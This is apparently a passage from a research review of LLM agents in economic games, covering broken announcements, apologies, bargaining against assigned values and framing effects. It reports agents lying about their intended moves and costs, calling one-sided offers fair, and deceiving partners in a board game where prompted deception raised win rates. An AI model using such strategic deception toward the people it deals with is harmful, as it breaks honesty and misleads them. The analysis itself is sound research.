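As the first section mentioned, the private plans are model output and may not reflect the process behind the action. Another weakness is that the prompts for the announcement and the final move both repeated the plan to the agent, so agents may have acted on their plans partly because they were reminded of them. Leaving the plan out of the final prompt in some games, or replacing it with a different one, would show how much the reminder affected the final move.

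### False announcements that gain nothing

Five agents can break nearly every announcement they make and still cooperate. In the Diner's Dilemma, they split the bill equally, and each orders either an expensive dish, which gives $10 of enjoyment and costs $8, or a cheap one, which gives $5 and costs $2. Switching to the expensive dish adds $5 of enjoyment but only $1.20 to an agent's share of the bill, so the agent gains $3.80 whatever the others order. But if everyone orders the expensive dish, each agent earns $2, compared with $3 if everyone orders the cheap one.

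The GPT-5.2 agents announced the cheap dish, ordered the expensive one and earned $2.00 each, as we would expect from agents trying to talk others into restraint while maximising their own payout. The Llama agents announced the expensive dish, ordered the cheap one and earned an average of $2.99. They broke their announcements slightly more often than the GPT-5.2 agents did, but they almost always cooperated.

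It's hard to find a preference that explains both what Llama said and what it did. An agent that cared only about its own payout would have ordered the expensive dish and earned $6.80 while the others ordered the cheap one. An agent that cared about the group would have ordered the cheap dish, but had no obvious reason to announce the expensive one. Shi and colleagues suggest that deception can be collectively coordinated, but the Llama agents didn't seem to see themselves as coordinating. They gave each other an average trust rating of 1.07, where 1 means the other agent "will definitely defect/lie".

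Llama did something similar in El Farol. Its agents almost always announced that they would go to the bar and then stayed home, so nobody earned anything. An agent that stays home earns $0 whether or not the others go, so it gains nothing by keeping them away.

The planning prompt may be partly responsible. It asks separately what the agent will do and what it will say, which could suggest to a model that the two should differ. This is probably not the whole explanation, because the prompt had the same structure in the Tragedy of the Commons, where Llama's break rate was low. The experiment is still worth repeating with a prompt that only asks the agent to plan its move.

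### Becoming honest without becoming cooperative

Some agents kept their word more often as the game went on. In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude did so because it stopped announcing the cheap dish, while its orders hardly changed. It broke all its announcements in the first round, 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% in later ones. Its average payoff stayed at about $2.00 throughout, which means that nearly every agent ordered the expensive dish in every round.

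The public goods game allows a more precise comparison. The average payoff there equals 5 plus half the average contribution, so we can work out contributions from the published payoffs:

| Model | Announcements broken, first and last round | Average contribution, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97%, 5% | 0.2, 0.1 tokens |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100%, 8% | 0, 2.1 tokens |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 89%, 90% | 2.0, 0.4 tokens |

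GPT-5.2 and Claude became honest at a similar rate, but GPT-5.2 ended up openly contributing almost nothing, while Claude contributed more than 40% of its tokens. Checking only whether the agents did what they announced would have missed this difference. Shi and colleagues say the fall in broken announcements is consistent with agents learning that deception doesn't benefit them, but could also come from habits that depend on the prompt.

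### Groups with more than one model

Shi and colleagues also mixed the models. These are the average payoffs in the Diner's Dilemma when one agent ran on a different model from the other four and announced first:

| One agent | Four others | Payoff of the one | Payoff of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | GPT | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| Llama | Claude | 0.02 | 2.62 |
| Claude | GPT | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| GPT | Llama | 4.15 | 2.60 |
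| Claude | Llama | 5.99 | 1.95 |

The gaps appeared in the first round, before the agents had any experience of each other, and lasted for all ten rounds. Announcing last didn't help Llama either. In that position, it earned $0.23 among GPT agents and lost $0.10 among Claude agents.

Shi and colleagues' explanation is that Llama treats announcements as commitments, so it orders the cheap dish when the others say they will, while GPT and Claude treat announcements as non-binding and order the expensive dish regardless.

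The payoff gaps are clear, but they don't establish this explanation. Everyone pays an equal share of the bill, so an agent that orders the expensive dish always ends the round $5 ahead of one that orders the cheap dish. A gap of $2.60 therefore means Llama ordered the cheap dish 52 percentage points more often than the Claude agents did. Among GPT agents, the difference was 31 points.

If Llama simply trusted announcements, we would expect the larger difference when it played with the agents that announced the cheap dish more often. Those were the GPT agents, judging by the published deception rates of 79% for GPT and 14% for Claude. When Llama played with copies of itself, it ordered the cheap dish even though the others had announced the expensive one. Llama may respond to announcements to some extent, but it may just be more willing than the other models to order the cheap dish.

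The result was reversed in groups with two Llama and three GPT agents, where the Llama agents earned $2.85 more than the GPT agents. Some of the deception rates for these groups look as if the models' labels had been swapped, so it's unclear how much weight this reversal deserves.

When GPT and Claude played together, neither did better, because both nearly always ordered the expensive dish. In the case Shi and colleagues describe, about 90% of announcements were deceptive in the first round and none were by the fourth, while trust ratings rose from about 1.3 to 4.0. The agents had learned to rely on each other's announcements but earned no more. This didn't happen in every mixed group. GPT agents playing with one Claude agent that announced first still had a deception rate of 66% over the ten rounds.

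A payoff gap doesn't always mean that one agent has exploited another. The largest gap in the study, $8.51, was in the El Farol game, where one Claude agent usually went to the bar while four Llama agents stayed at home. The Claude agent's choice didn't reduce the Llama agents' payoffs.

### Apologies and the next move

An apology is also cheap talk if it costs nothing. In the experiments that included trial 612, Ufeoshi and colleagues compared the apologies of four models with their next moves. This is how often the agents cooperated after one had defected against a cooperating partner, in the scripted last round, and then apologised:

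| Model | Apologising agent | Its partner |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% |

Claude cooperated only 41% of the time when it didn't apologise, so its apologies gave some indication of what it would do. After both players had defected, however, Mistral cooperated less often when it apologised (49% of the time) than when it didn't (94%). The agents chose whether to apologise, so these differences don't show that apologising changed what they did next.

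An agent's stated reason for apologizing did not reliably indicate whether both players would then cooperate. When the prompt included an earlier round and agents that had exploited their partner gave "repair trust" as their reason for apologizing, both players then cooperated about 74% of the time for Claude but only 23% for Mistral.

A message should be more credible if the sender has to give something up to send it, because an agent that intends to defect has less reason to make that sacrifice. In a second experiment, Ufeoshi and colleagues let apologising agents take over some of their partner's penalty points. After exploiting their partner, GPT-5.5 agents took over points in 29 of 30 trials and Gemini agents in 8 of 30, and both players cooperated afterwards in every one of those trials. With Claude agents, mutual cooperation was less common when they took over points (3 of 14 trials)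 than when they only apologised (9 of 16). Mistral agents took over points in all 30 trials, but both players cooperated in just one.

Giving away the points may not have been much of a sacrifice. The points adjusted the penalties from a round the researchers had scripted and didn't affect the payoffs of the next move. An agent that didn't care about those points could have given them away as easily as it could apologize.

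Some agents also kept their word while describing their move wrongly. In trial 2884, two copies of Claude described mutual defection as cooperation, and Mistral made a similar mistake systematically in the second experiment. When, according to the script, Mistral had cooperated and its partner had defected, Mistral apologised and said it wanted to rebuild cooperation. An automatic classifier labelled all 30 of Mistral's accompanying explanations as encouraging both players to choose Option A, the defecting option. Mistral then chose Option A in all 30 trials, while its partner chose the cooperative option in 21.

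Mistral chose the option it recommended every time, but that option was defection according to the payoffs, even though Mistral had talked of cooperation. Whether it acted as announced depends on which comparison we make. As with trial 612, Ufeoshi and colleagues can't tell what caused the mismatch. A study of broken announcements should therefore record separately which option an agent named, what it claimed the option would achieve, and which option it chose.

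### Talking changes the moves themselves

So far, this section has judged agents' words by their moves. But being able to talk can also change the moves, even though it doesn't change the payoffs. Lorè and colleagues had pairs of agents play ten rounds of four games, with or without a one-sentence message before each move. They used four small open-weight models and six framings, for a total of 19,200 games.

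The agents changed their move from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. Messages made play significantly steadier in 71 of 96 combinations of model, game and framing, and less steady in five, all five of which had social or team framings.

The agents' preferences do not easily explain how they behaved without messages. In Harmony, one of the games, the players' interests do not conflict. An agent earns 5 or 3 points from the first option and 1 or 0 from the second, and the first option also gives its partner more. An agent should therefore choose the first option whether it cares about its own points, both players' points or its lead over its partner. Yet in more than 98% of the Harmony games without messages, both copies of Qwen 2.5 7B, one of the four models, switched options after every round. Because this switching was a habit, researchers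 cannot use it to infer the agents' preferences.

Messages also made play more cooperative. In the prisoner's dilemma, the share of cooperative moves rose from 59% to 82%. We can't conclude that the agents kept their promises, because Lorè and colleagues measured how often agents repeated a move, not whether the move matched the message.

Some of the effect may not have depended on what the messages said. Lorè and colleagues replayed the agents' decisions with the earlier history fixed and replaced only the latest message. For Qwen, the partner's real message lowered the expected rate of switching by 12.9 percentage points compared with no message, while a few unrelated sentences, on topics such as the colour of the sky and the number of sides of a square, lowered it by 7.4. For Falcon 3 7B, the unrelated sentences had about as much effect as the real message. When the prompt presented the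 same sentences as coming from the partner, they made all four models less steady.

These models are much smaller than those in the other two studies, and larger models may not alternate in this way. But the result is a reason not to assume that an agent's moves in a silent game show its true preferences and that its moves after a conversation distort them. Qwen's moves after a conversation look more like the choices of an agent that prefers some outcomes to others.

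### What a broken announcement reveals about preferences

If an agent understands the game and deliberately breaks its word, it prefers the result of its move to keeping its word. In the Diner's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 broke its word for $3.80 a round. But it was prompted to maximise its payout, with no mention of honesty, so this is evidence that it followed the instruction, and we still don't know how much it values honesty by default. Claude always kept its word in Weakest Link, but this doesn't show that it values honesty either, because it had nothing to gain by lying.

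A broken announcement is even weaker evidence of how an agent wants the others to fare. GPT-5.2 and Llama agents broke their word almost equally often in the Diner's Dilemma, but one group did so by taking the uncooperative option and the other by giving up money to cooperate. To infer concern for others, a researcher has to look at the move and its payoffs, and rule out that the agent changed its mind because of what it heard.

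Two changes to the design would make announcements more informative. The first is to vary whether the other agents can still respond to an announcement. If an agent announces the cheap dish when the others can hear it, but the expensive one when their orders are already final, its announcements are attempts to influence them. The second is to remove the instruction to maximise payouts and vary what an agent gains by breaking its word, from $3.80 down to a few cents. An agent that lies for $3.80 but not for 10 cents puts some value on honesty, and the amount at which it starts lying would give a rough estimate of that value.

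## Do agents negotiate for what they say matters to them?

Bargaining makes it easier to compare an agent's words with its aims, because researchers can tell the agent exactly how much each outcome is worth to it. In experiments from 2026, agents sometimes called lopsided deals balanced, and sometimes accepted deals worth less to them than walking away. The second happened far more often when models didn't reason before answering, which suggests that they often lost track of their assigned values rather than caring about something else.

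### Assigned values and fallbacks

The simplest design has one item and one price. The seller has a private cost c and the buyer a private value v, so a sale at price p is worth p − c to the seller and v − p to the buyer. Each agent also has a fallback payoff, which it gets if the talks fail. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) used this design with ten models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and set both fallbacks to zero. The prompt told each agent to maximise its own expected payoff and said that agreement, equality and fairness would earn it nothing extra.

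When a negotiation covers several issues, researchers assign points to the options on each one. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), five parties negotiated over a project with five issues, each with four options. In one game, a company called SkyDrop could earn up to 44 points on noise and environmental controls, 26 on the treatment of workers, and 10 on each of the other three issues. Its fallback was 62 points. A deal needed four of the five votes, and one party had secret instructions to prevent any deal.

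All of these are assigned preferences, so an agent's default preferences show up only where they get in the way.

### Checking deals against the assigned values

Suppose an agent sells machines and negotiates over the price and the delivery date. The prompt gives it 60 points for a high price, 40 for slow delivery, none for a low price or fast delivery, and 30 if it makes no deal.

| Deal | Points | Compared with no deal |
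|---|---|---|
| High price, slow delivery | 100 | +70 |
| High price, fast delivery | 60 | +30 |
| Low price, slow delivery | 40 | +10 |
| Low price, fast delivery | 0 | −30 |

If we ask this agent which issue matters most, it should say the price. We can then check its decisions in three ways:

- Does it accept a deal below its fallback? Only a low price with fast delivery would fail this check.
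- Does it trade away its most important issue? It would do so if it chose a low price with slow delivery when the buyer was also offering a high price with fast delivery.
- Does it refuse a deal that beats its fallback? Turning down a low price with slow delivery would cost it 10 points if no further offer could follow.

The last two checks depend on what other outcomes the agent could have reached. An agent has good reason to give up the high price if the buyer will never pay it, or to refuse a mediocre offer if a better one is likely. The first check has no such exceptions in a single negotiation.

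Sometimes the first two checks coincide. If SkyDrop gets its favourite options on everything except noise and environmental controls, it can accept its second choice there and still score 83. Its third choice would lower its score to 59, below its fallback. But it can concede everything on the treatment of workers and still score 75.

### Inferring issue weights from offers

If we don't know an agent's points, we can estimate them from its decisions on final offers. Accepting both of the middle deals in the table shows that each is worth at least 30 points to the agent, but not which issue matters more. To find out, a researcher can raise the fallback in separate games:

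| Fallback | Low price, slow delivery | High price, fast delivery |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | Accepts | Accepts |
| 45 | Refuses | Accepts |
| 55 | Refuses | Accepts |
| 65 | Refuses | Refuses |

Slow delivery is therefore worth between 35 and 45 points to this agent, and a high price between 55 and 65.

Real agents make noisier choices, so the researcher would need many decisions and the logit rule from earlier:

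P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ × (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ − fallback))).

Here x₁ is 1 if the price is high and 0 if it's low, x₂ is 1 if delivery is slow and 0 if it's fast, and w₁ and w₂ are the issue weights. A regression on accepted and refused offers estimates λw₁, λw₂ and λ, which is the effect of the fallback with its sign reversed. Dividing the first two by λ gives the weights in points. If the fallback never varies, the regression can't separate λ from the weights, but the ratio λw₁ / λw₂ still shows the relative importance of the two issues. When the prompt assigns the points, the researcher can also check the method by comparing the estimated weights with the assigned ones.

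Votes can depend on trust in the proposer as well as on the issues. Sarker and colleagues gave some agents a score for how far they trusted each party, based on earlier games. Among offers that beat the voter's fallback, acceptance rates were 9 to 40 percentage points higher when the voter trusted the proposer than when it distrusted the proposer. If a distrusted party kept proposing fast delivery, a regression that ignored trust would overstate how much the agent minds it.

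The role assigned in the prompt also affects how agents negotiate. In games without trust scores, agents that Sarker and colleagues assigned the role of hard bargainer rejected 72% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 81% (Grok 4.1 Fast) of the offers that were better than their fallback. But their prompt told them to reject offers that were only slightly better, so these rejections don't show that they ignored their assigned preferences.

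### Asking agents for their weights

A researcher could also ask an agent to report its weights. In one condition, Sarker and colleagues had agents rate the other parties' trustworthiness after each game, then list the criteria they had used and the approximate weight of each. These weights concern trustworthiness, not which issues the agents cared about or how they decided to vote.

Across six model configurations, agents put 68% to 80% of their reported weight on consistency and willingness to compromise. They put at most 5% on obstruction, even though every game had a party trying to prevent a deal. From one game to the next, agents moved an average of 27% to 35% of the weight to different categories.

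Sarker and colleagues caution that the reported criteria may not determine the trust ratings. Even if they do, two agents can apply the same criterion in opposite ways. Hard bargainers often saw a party's steady rejection as predictable and reliable, while agents with a more pragmatic role saw it as inflexible. In one condition, Grok's hard bargainers gave the saboteur an average trust score of 0.56, compared with 0.31 from its pragmatic agents.

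A better test would estimate which behaviours predict the trust ratings and compare the results with the reported weights, as Freedman and Toni did for choices between drugs.

### Why opening demands and claims of fairness reveal little

Unlike its decision on a final offer, an agent's opening demand depends on what it expects the other side to do next. A seller that opens by asking for 70 might have a cost of 65, or it might have a cost of 35 and hope the buyer will pay double.

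Erdogan and colleagues' auctions show that agents' demands can change a lot while their values stay fixed. Three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price without seeing the others' prices. In one condition they knew only how the buyers' values and the sellers' costs ranked, and in another they knew the exact numbers. With exact numbers, sellers in all ten models set higher markups over their costs on average, although the costs were the same. Many profitable trades then failed because the seller asked for more than the buyer offered. Claude Opus 5.5 agents achieved 64% of the possible gains, compared with 95% when they knew only the rankings.

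Claims of fairness reveal little about an agent's preferences because an agent can call any offer fair. In a trade between two GPT-5.1 agents, one called its counteroffer "more balanced" even though it would have raised that agent's own share of the gains from 26.7% to 93.3%. The other agent objected, and they settled on a more even deal. Both knew each other's exact values, so the claim was easy to check. When values are private, the other side can't tell whether such a claim is true.

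### Three causes of mismatch

If an agent's words or moves don't fit its assigned values, it may be misstating them on purpose, it may have lost track of them, or a default habit may be overriding them. A researcher can copy the transcript and ask the agent privately what a deal is worth to it. The likely results are:

| Cause | Private answer | Pattern in play |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic misstatement | Correct | False claims that favour the agent, but decisions that fit its values |
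| Poor tracking | Wrong, or right only after a prompt to calculate | Errors in both directions |
| Default habit | Correct | The same kind of departure whatever the assigned values |

### Strategic misstatement

In one of Erdogan and colleagues' negotiations, Claude Sonnet 5 was selling an item that cost it 22.4 to a GPT-5.1 buyer that valued it at 26.6. The buyer offered 25. In its private reasoning, the seller noted that this would earn it 2.6 but decided to push for more. It told the buyer that 25 was below its cost and asked for 34. The buyer then reasoned that the seller's cost was probably somewhat above 25.

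So far this looks like strategic misstatement, because the seller calculated its gain correctly and its false claim could have raised the price. But the seller also refused the buyer's last offer of 26, again saying it was below cost. No further offers were possible, so the seller gave up a gain of 3.6 and got nothing in return. It may have been staying consistent with its earlier claim, or it may have come to rely on that claim instead of its real cost. Erdogan and colleagues warn that the example doesn't establish an intent to deceive.

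False statements seem fairly common when agents have secret goals. In *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), agents negotiated private, non-binding deals in a board game about conquering territory. 20.2% of the models' negotiations included a deceptive message, judging by the agents' private rationales, which may not be accurate for the reasons given earlier. Prompting agents to deceive when necessary raised their win rate from 22.2% to 32.7%, so deception can serve an assigned goal.

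### Losing track of assigned values

Strategic misstatement can't explain why an agent would accept a deal that leaves it worse off than no deal. In another of Erdogan and colleagues' negotiations, between two copies of Claude Sonnet 5, the seller's cost was 35 and the buyer's value was 41.4. Both knew that a mutually profitable price existed, but neither knew the other's figure. The seller opened at 70. The buyer offered 32 and suggested finding "a fair middle ground". The seller came down to 55, and the buyer accepted, though it would have lost 13.6 at that price. A safeguard in the experiment blocked the sale, so neither agent earned anything.

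A price of 38.2 would have split the gains evenly. The midpoint between the first two offers was 51, at which the buyer would still have lost 9.6. The seller's opening demand was so far above anything the buyer could profitably pay that looking for a middle ground between the offers led away from a fair price.

The buyer accepted the deal at a loss, but in its private reasoning it calculated that loss and ended with "reject instead". Its acceptance is therefore weak evidence that it valued compromise more than money. The order of the output may explain the contradiction. The prompt asked for a decision first, then a price, a public message and the private reasoning. If the model filled in these fields in order, it had already accepted by the time it did the arithmetic. Asking for the reasoning first would test this explanation.

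Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a loss-making deal 13 times, although its written reasoning favored rejection in 11 of those cases. This happened in 8 of the 90 negotiations in which agents knew only their own numbers, 5 of the 90 in which they also knew that a profitable price existed, and none of the 90 in which they knew both sides' numbers. Seeing both sides' numbers may have helped agents notice a loss, or it may have kept the other side from proposing such prices. The share of loss-making offers that agents accepted in each condition would distinguish these explanations.

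Sarker and colleagues provide broader evidence that poor tracking matters. The table shows how often agreements in their games without trust scores included a party accepting less than its fallback:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 67.8% | 14.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 45.9% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Not tested | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Not tested | 0% |

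The assigned points and the instructions were the same with and without reasoning, so they can't explain the gap. The obvious explanation is that adding up five scores and comparing the total with a fallback is hard without intermediate steps, but reasoning might also suppress a habit of agreeing. Asking the non-reasoning models for the score of each deal before they vote would help distinguish these explanations. If they calculated the score correctly and still accepted deals worth less than their fallback, arithmetic wouldn't be the problem.

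A high agreement rate isn't a good measure of negotiating skill. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 Mini reached a deal in 99.5% of games, but more than two-thirds of those deals left at least one party worse off than its fallback.

This kind of error appeared in the first tests of language models in such games. *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) adapted a role-play exercise used to teach negotiation, in which six parties negotiate over five issues. GPT-3.5 proposed deals below its own minimum 19% to 27% of the time, depending on the prompt, while GPT-4 did so at most 3.6% of the time.

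Agents can also track their own points correctly but misjudge what their vote will do. In about 90% of the failed games in which Gemini agents had trust scores, at least one proposal beat the fallback of every party except the saboteur, but failed because a hard bargainer and the saboteur both voted against it. The hard bargainer had usually identified the saboteur, but it recognised in its private reasoning only 0.8% of the time that this made its own vote decisive. Some of these refusals may have been reasonable attempts to get a better deal later, but an agent that doesn't realise its vote is decisive can't properly weigh the risk of refusing.

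### Habits of conceding

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 people with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two models from 2024. Groups of three traded coloured chips. Everyone valued a green chip at $0.50, and each player had private values between $0.10 and $1.00 for the other colours. Each group made nine proposals, and players could always keep their chips for a gain of zero. There was no conversation beyond the proposals.

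A third kind of player, the Bayesian agent, was a program that estimated the other players' values from the trades they accepted or refused, then proposed the trade with the highest expected gain for itself. Groups of these agents captured 74% to 80% of the possible gains, depending on the number of colours. With three colours, GPT-4o groups captured 62% and human groups 59%.

GPT-4o and people got similar totals in different ways. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for. The language models often offered more, sometimes five chips for one, and more of their proposals would have lost them money. Other copies of the same model usually accepted these offers and gained what the first copy gave up, so the losses didn't show in the group total. Qian and colleagues didn't mix different types of players in the same game, so we don't know how much a GPT-4o agent would have lost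 to a Bayesian one.

The models' offers were too generous more often than too greedy, whereas random arithmetic errors should produce both about equally often. Poor arithmetic could still explain some of the loss-making proposals. A second prompt, which had the model draft several proposals and choose between them, didn't substantially improve the results. Together, these results point to a habit of conceding, although the models may also have believed that only generous offers would succeed. Qian and colleagues suggest that training on cooperative dialogue could be responsible, but didn't test this.

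The people in the study weren't simply fair, either, because trading equal numbers of chips doesn't always give both players equal gains. If one player values blue chips at $0.20 and another values them at $0.55, trading one of the first player's blue chips for one of the second's green chips earns the first player $0.30 and the second $0.05. When asked about their strategies afterwards, people mentioned maximising profit in 112 responses and collaboration in 56, but neither was correlated with how well they did. A mismatch between what negotiators say and how the negotiation turns out occurs in people as well as in language models.

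Newer models also seem quick to agree. In O'Neill and colleagues' board game, Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted the first proposal without a counteroffer in 79.8% of its deals, compared with 56.3% for people. This could be habit, or good judgement if the first proposals were good.

### Do agents split evenly whatever they're told?

Erdogan and colleagues' shortest negotiations suggest that models don't always split gains evenly when they bargain, even though models offered close to half in many of the money-division games described earlier. These negotiations allowed only two messages, so they were in effect ultimatum games. When both agents knew the exact cost and value, GPT-5.1 sellers got 97.3% of the gains from agreed sales if they made the offer, and 0.4% if the buyer made it. The prompt said that fairness earned nothing, which may have overridden a habit of splitting evenly, but the models and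 the task also differed from those in the earlier studies.

Longer negotiations produced more even deals. Erdogan and colleagues scored each deal as 4s(1 − s), where s is the seller's share of the gains, so an even split scores 1 and a completely one-sided deal scores 0. With exact information, Claude Opus 5.5's average score rose from 0.24 with two messages to 0.92 with six. If all negotiations of the same length ended in the same split, these scores would correspond to splits of about 94:6 and 64:36.

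The extra bargaining power of an agent that can make a counteroffer doesn't seem enough to explain Claude Opus 5.5's more even deals. In the six-message version, the agent that spoke first also made the last possible offer, in the fifth message, and waiting didn't reduce the gains. A first mover that cared only about its payoff, and expected its partner to accept any profit at the end, could hold out and then demand nearly everything. Grok 4.7 came close to this. Its sellers got 98.7% of the gains when they started and 17.4% when the buyer did. Claude Opus 5.5's deals could be more even because it tends to compromise, fails to plan as far as the last offer, or expects a partner to refuse a small share out of spite.

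Giving the buyer and seller different payoffs for walking away would help separate these explanations. Suppose a sale creates gains of 10, and the seller would get 6 by walking away while the buyer would get nothing. An even split gives the seller only 5, so the seller should refuse it, even if it can't plan ahead and expects the buyer to reject any offer of less than half. If the seller accepts, and the transcript shows that it identified 5 as less than 6, a habit of splitting evenly becomes the most likely explanation.

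## Do preferences survive a change of wording, labels, language or partner?

If an agent splits money evenly because it dislikes inequality, it should do so whether the prompt describes a bargaining game or a sale of foreign currency. A researcher can check this by presenting one game in several forms with the same payoffs, then comparing the agent's moves and its answers about what it wants. In the studies below, changing the description often changed models' moves a lot, and sometimes reversed which of two models looked more generous. But a changed move isn't always a mistake, because a description can tell the agent something new or invoke a different norm.

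### Which changes should matter?

Here are seven changes to a prisoner's dilemma, roughly in order of how little they should matter:

| Change | Example | Could a different move be reasonable? |
|---|---|---|
| Option order | Defection comes first in the list | No |
| Action letters | Cooperation is B instead of A | No |
| Units | 300 cents instead of $3 | No, if the amounts are equal |
| Payoff scale | Every payoff is ten times larger | Sometimes |
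| Language | Vietnamese instead of English | Perhaps, if the language suggests who the partner is or which norms apply |
| Story | A business deal instead of a village project | Yes, if the story invokes a norm |
| Described partner | "A copy of you" instead of "another AI agent" | Yes, if it changes the agent's beliefs or its concern for the partner |

The order and letter labels of the options can matter in a coordination game. Two players who have to pick the same option without talking can sensibly both pick the first one if they know they have the same list. Researchers can remove this reason for picking the first option by shuffling the list separately for each player and telling both players that the lists were shuffled this way.

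Multiplying every payoff by ten makes differences in Fehr–Schmidt utility ten times larger without changing how the options rank, so an agent with the same precision will pick the better option more reliably. Larger stakes can also change the ranking if the agent cares about something besides payoffs. An agent that would give up at most 3 points to avoid cheating won't cheat to gain 2 points but will cheat to gain 20.

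Comparing an agent's stated preferences with its moves helps to explain why a new description of a game changes how it plays. If both change, the description may have changed what the agent wants, but if only the moves change, it more likely affected the agent's beliefs, its understanding of the rules or the precision of its choices. The model experiments below don't allow this comparison because they recorded moves, and sometimes explanations, but didn't separately ask agents which outcomes they preferred.

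### Spread within a model and gaps between models

Suppose two models each play 100 one-round prisoner's dilemmas under four framings. These cooperation rates are invented, and the last column gives an alternative set of results for Model 2:

| Framing | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 2, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, cooperation is A | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| Neutral, cooperation is B | 62% | 44% | 66% |
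| Business story | 38% | 20% | 54% |
| Community story | 86% | 66% | 30% |
| Average | 64% | 45% | 45% |

Both models' cooperation rates change with the story used to frame the game. Model 1's rate varies by 48 percentage points across framings, while the average gap between the models is only 19. Still, with the first set of results for Model 2, Model 1 cooperates 18 to 20 points more often than Model 2 under every framing.

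With the alternative results, the average gap is also 19 points, but the individual gaps are 40, −4, −16 and 56. A researcher who used only the community story would call Model 1 far more cooperative, and one who used only the business story would say the opposite. It is therefore useful to compare the average gap with the standard deviation of the gap across framings, which is about 1 point in the first case and 34 in the second.

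Model 1's 8-point drop after the letters changed could be noise. Each rate comes from 100 games, so the margin of error for the difference between two rates near 50% is about 14 points.

Even a consistent gap between two models might come from their beliefs about what the partner will do. The researcher should therefore repeat the games with a partner that the agent knows will cooperate, and check that both models understand the payoffs and choose precisely. If the gap remains under each framing, it's reasonable to call it a difference in preference, at least for the kinds of framing tested.

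### Letters and position

A model that favors the letter A can look cooperative if A is the label for cooperating. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) ran eight models through six games, 100 times each. Four of the games offered a choice between Option A and Option B, with A always first. Choosing A meant cooperating in two of these games and paying to punish someone who had behaved badly in the other two.

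Gemini 2.0 Flash chose A in 396 of its 400 trials across these four games. It may be both very cooperative and very willing to punish, but a habit of choosing A would produce the same results. GPT-4o chose A at least 95 times out of 100 in three of the games but only 13 times in the fourth, so such a habit can't explain all of its choices. Swapping the letters and the order in half of the trials would have distinguished the two explanations for Gemini.

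The position of other text can also matter. Cook and colleagues gave models 60 personas in the dictator game, placing each description either in the system message, which holds standing instructions, or in the user's message. The placement changed Gemma 3's average offer by 18.5 percentage points, but changed the offers of the other six models compared by at most 3 points. A model might reasonably follow a persona more closely when it appears among standing instructions. Still, a study that used only one placement would have misjudged how generous Gemma 3 is when playing these personas.

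### Payoff scale and language

*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) tested three models in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the normal payoffs, one-tenth of those payoffs, and ten times those payoffs. Each setting had 400 decisions. GPT-4o defected more as the payoffs shrank, Mistral Large defected more as they grew, and Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no clear pattern.

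Mistral's behaviour is consistent with an agent that weighs payoffs against a fixed aversion to breaking a norm, because the aversion matters relatively less when payoffs are larger. GPT-4o's behaviour could be due to noise, which has more effect when payoffs are small. Noise would make a mostly cooperative agent defect more, but it couldn't push cooperation below 50%. Li and Shirado also found that OpenAI's o1 cooperated somewhat more in a public goods game when everyone started with more points.

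The agents may also have misread the numbers, which were penalties to keep low. In the normal version, mutual defection gave each agent 6 penalty points and mutual cooperation gave each 2. An agent that mistook the penalties for rewards would think mutual defection was the better outcome for both. Huynh and colleagues suspect that Claude made this kind of mistake in Vietnamese at the smallest scale. They had assigned every agent a cooperative or selfish personality, so none of these results describes default preferences.

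Language had a larger effect in their public goods game, in which three agents each decided whether to contribute 10 units. Agents generally contributed more often in English than in Vietnamese, and the gap reached 29 percentage points among agents told to be cooperative. GPT-4o had the largest gap, while Mistral Large contributed about equally often in both languages. Agents told to be selfish contributed at most about 2% of the time in either language.

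The gap among cooperative agents may come from conflicting instructions. The printed English prompt gives the agent its personality and then tells it to maximise its personal payoff. An agent can't fully cooperate and maximise its own payoff in a public goods game, so the language may have affected which instruction it followed. The Vietnamese word for "cooperative" may also have slightly different connotations. Researchers could test these explanations by removing the instruction about personal payoff and trying several translations.

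It isn't clear that Vietnamese makes models less cooperative in general. Huynh and colleagues classified strategies in the prisoner's dilemma and, in their main text, associated Vietnamese with unconditional defection. But in their appendix, unconditional defection is most common in English and unconditional cooperation is most common in Vietnamese. The public goods averages also come from only six to ten runs per condition.

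### Hiding the dictator game in another story

Cook and colleagues disguised the dictator game while keeping its monetary payoffs. In one version, a traveller can exchange leftover yen at full value or sell them to an acquaintance at a discount. The discount serves as the offer, and if the acquaintance refuses, the traveller still gets full value elsewhere. In another, a landlord can reduce a tenant's rent, and a third involves a currency trader and an institutional buyer. In each version, the person making the offer earns most by offering nothing.

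The table gives estimates from Cook and colleagues' regressions for very small sums and prompts that didn't ask for an explanation. The first column covers the version of the game in which the model divides a pot with the user.

| Model | Dividing a pot | Selling yen | Reducing rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 51% | 39% | 22% |
| Phi 4 | 54% | 53% | 16% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 36% | 16% | 23% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 34% | 13% | 26% |
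| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 13% |

Offers mostly fell, and the two Llama 4 models offered nothing in either currency story. But Gemma 3, which seemed completely selfish in the original game, became more generous in the landlord story. Phi 4 offered much more than Phi 4 Reasoning Plus when dividing a pot but less when reducing rent, so these results don't show which model is more generous in general. Both patterns appear in each of the two landlord prompts, although one prompt asks a tenant to predict the landlord's offer and so elicits a belief rather than a choice.

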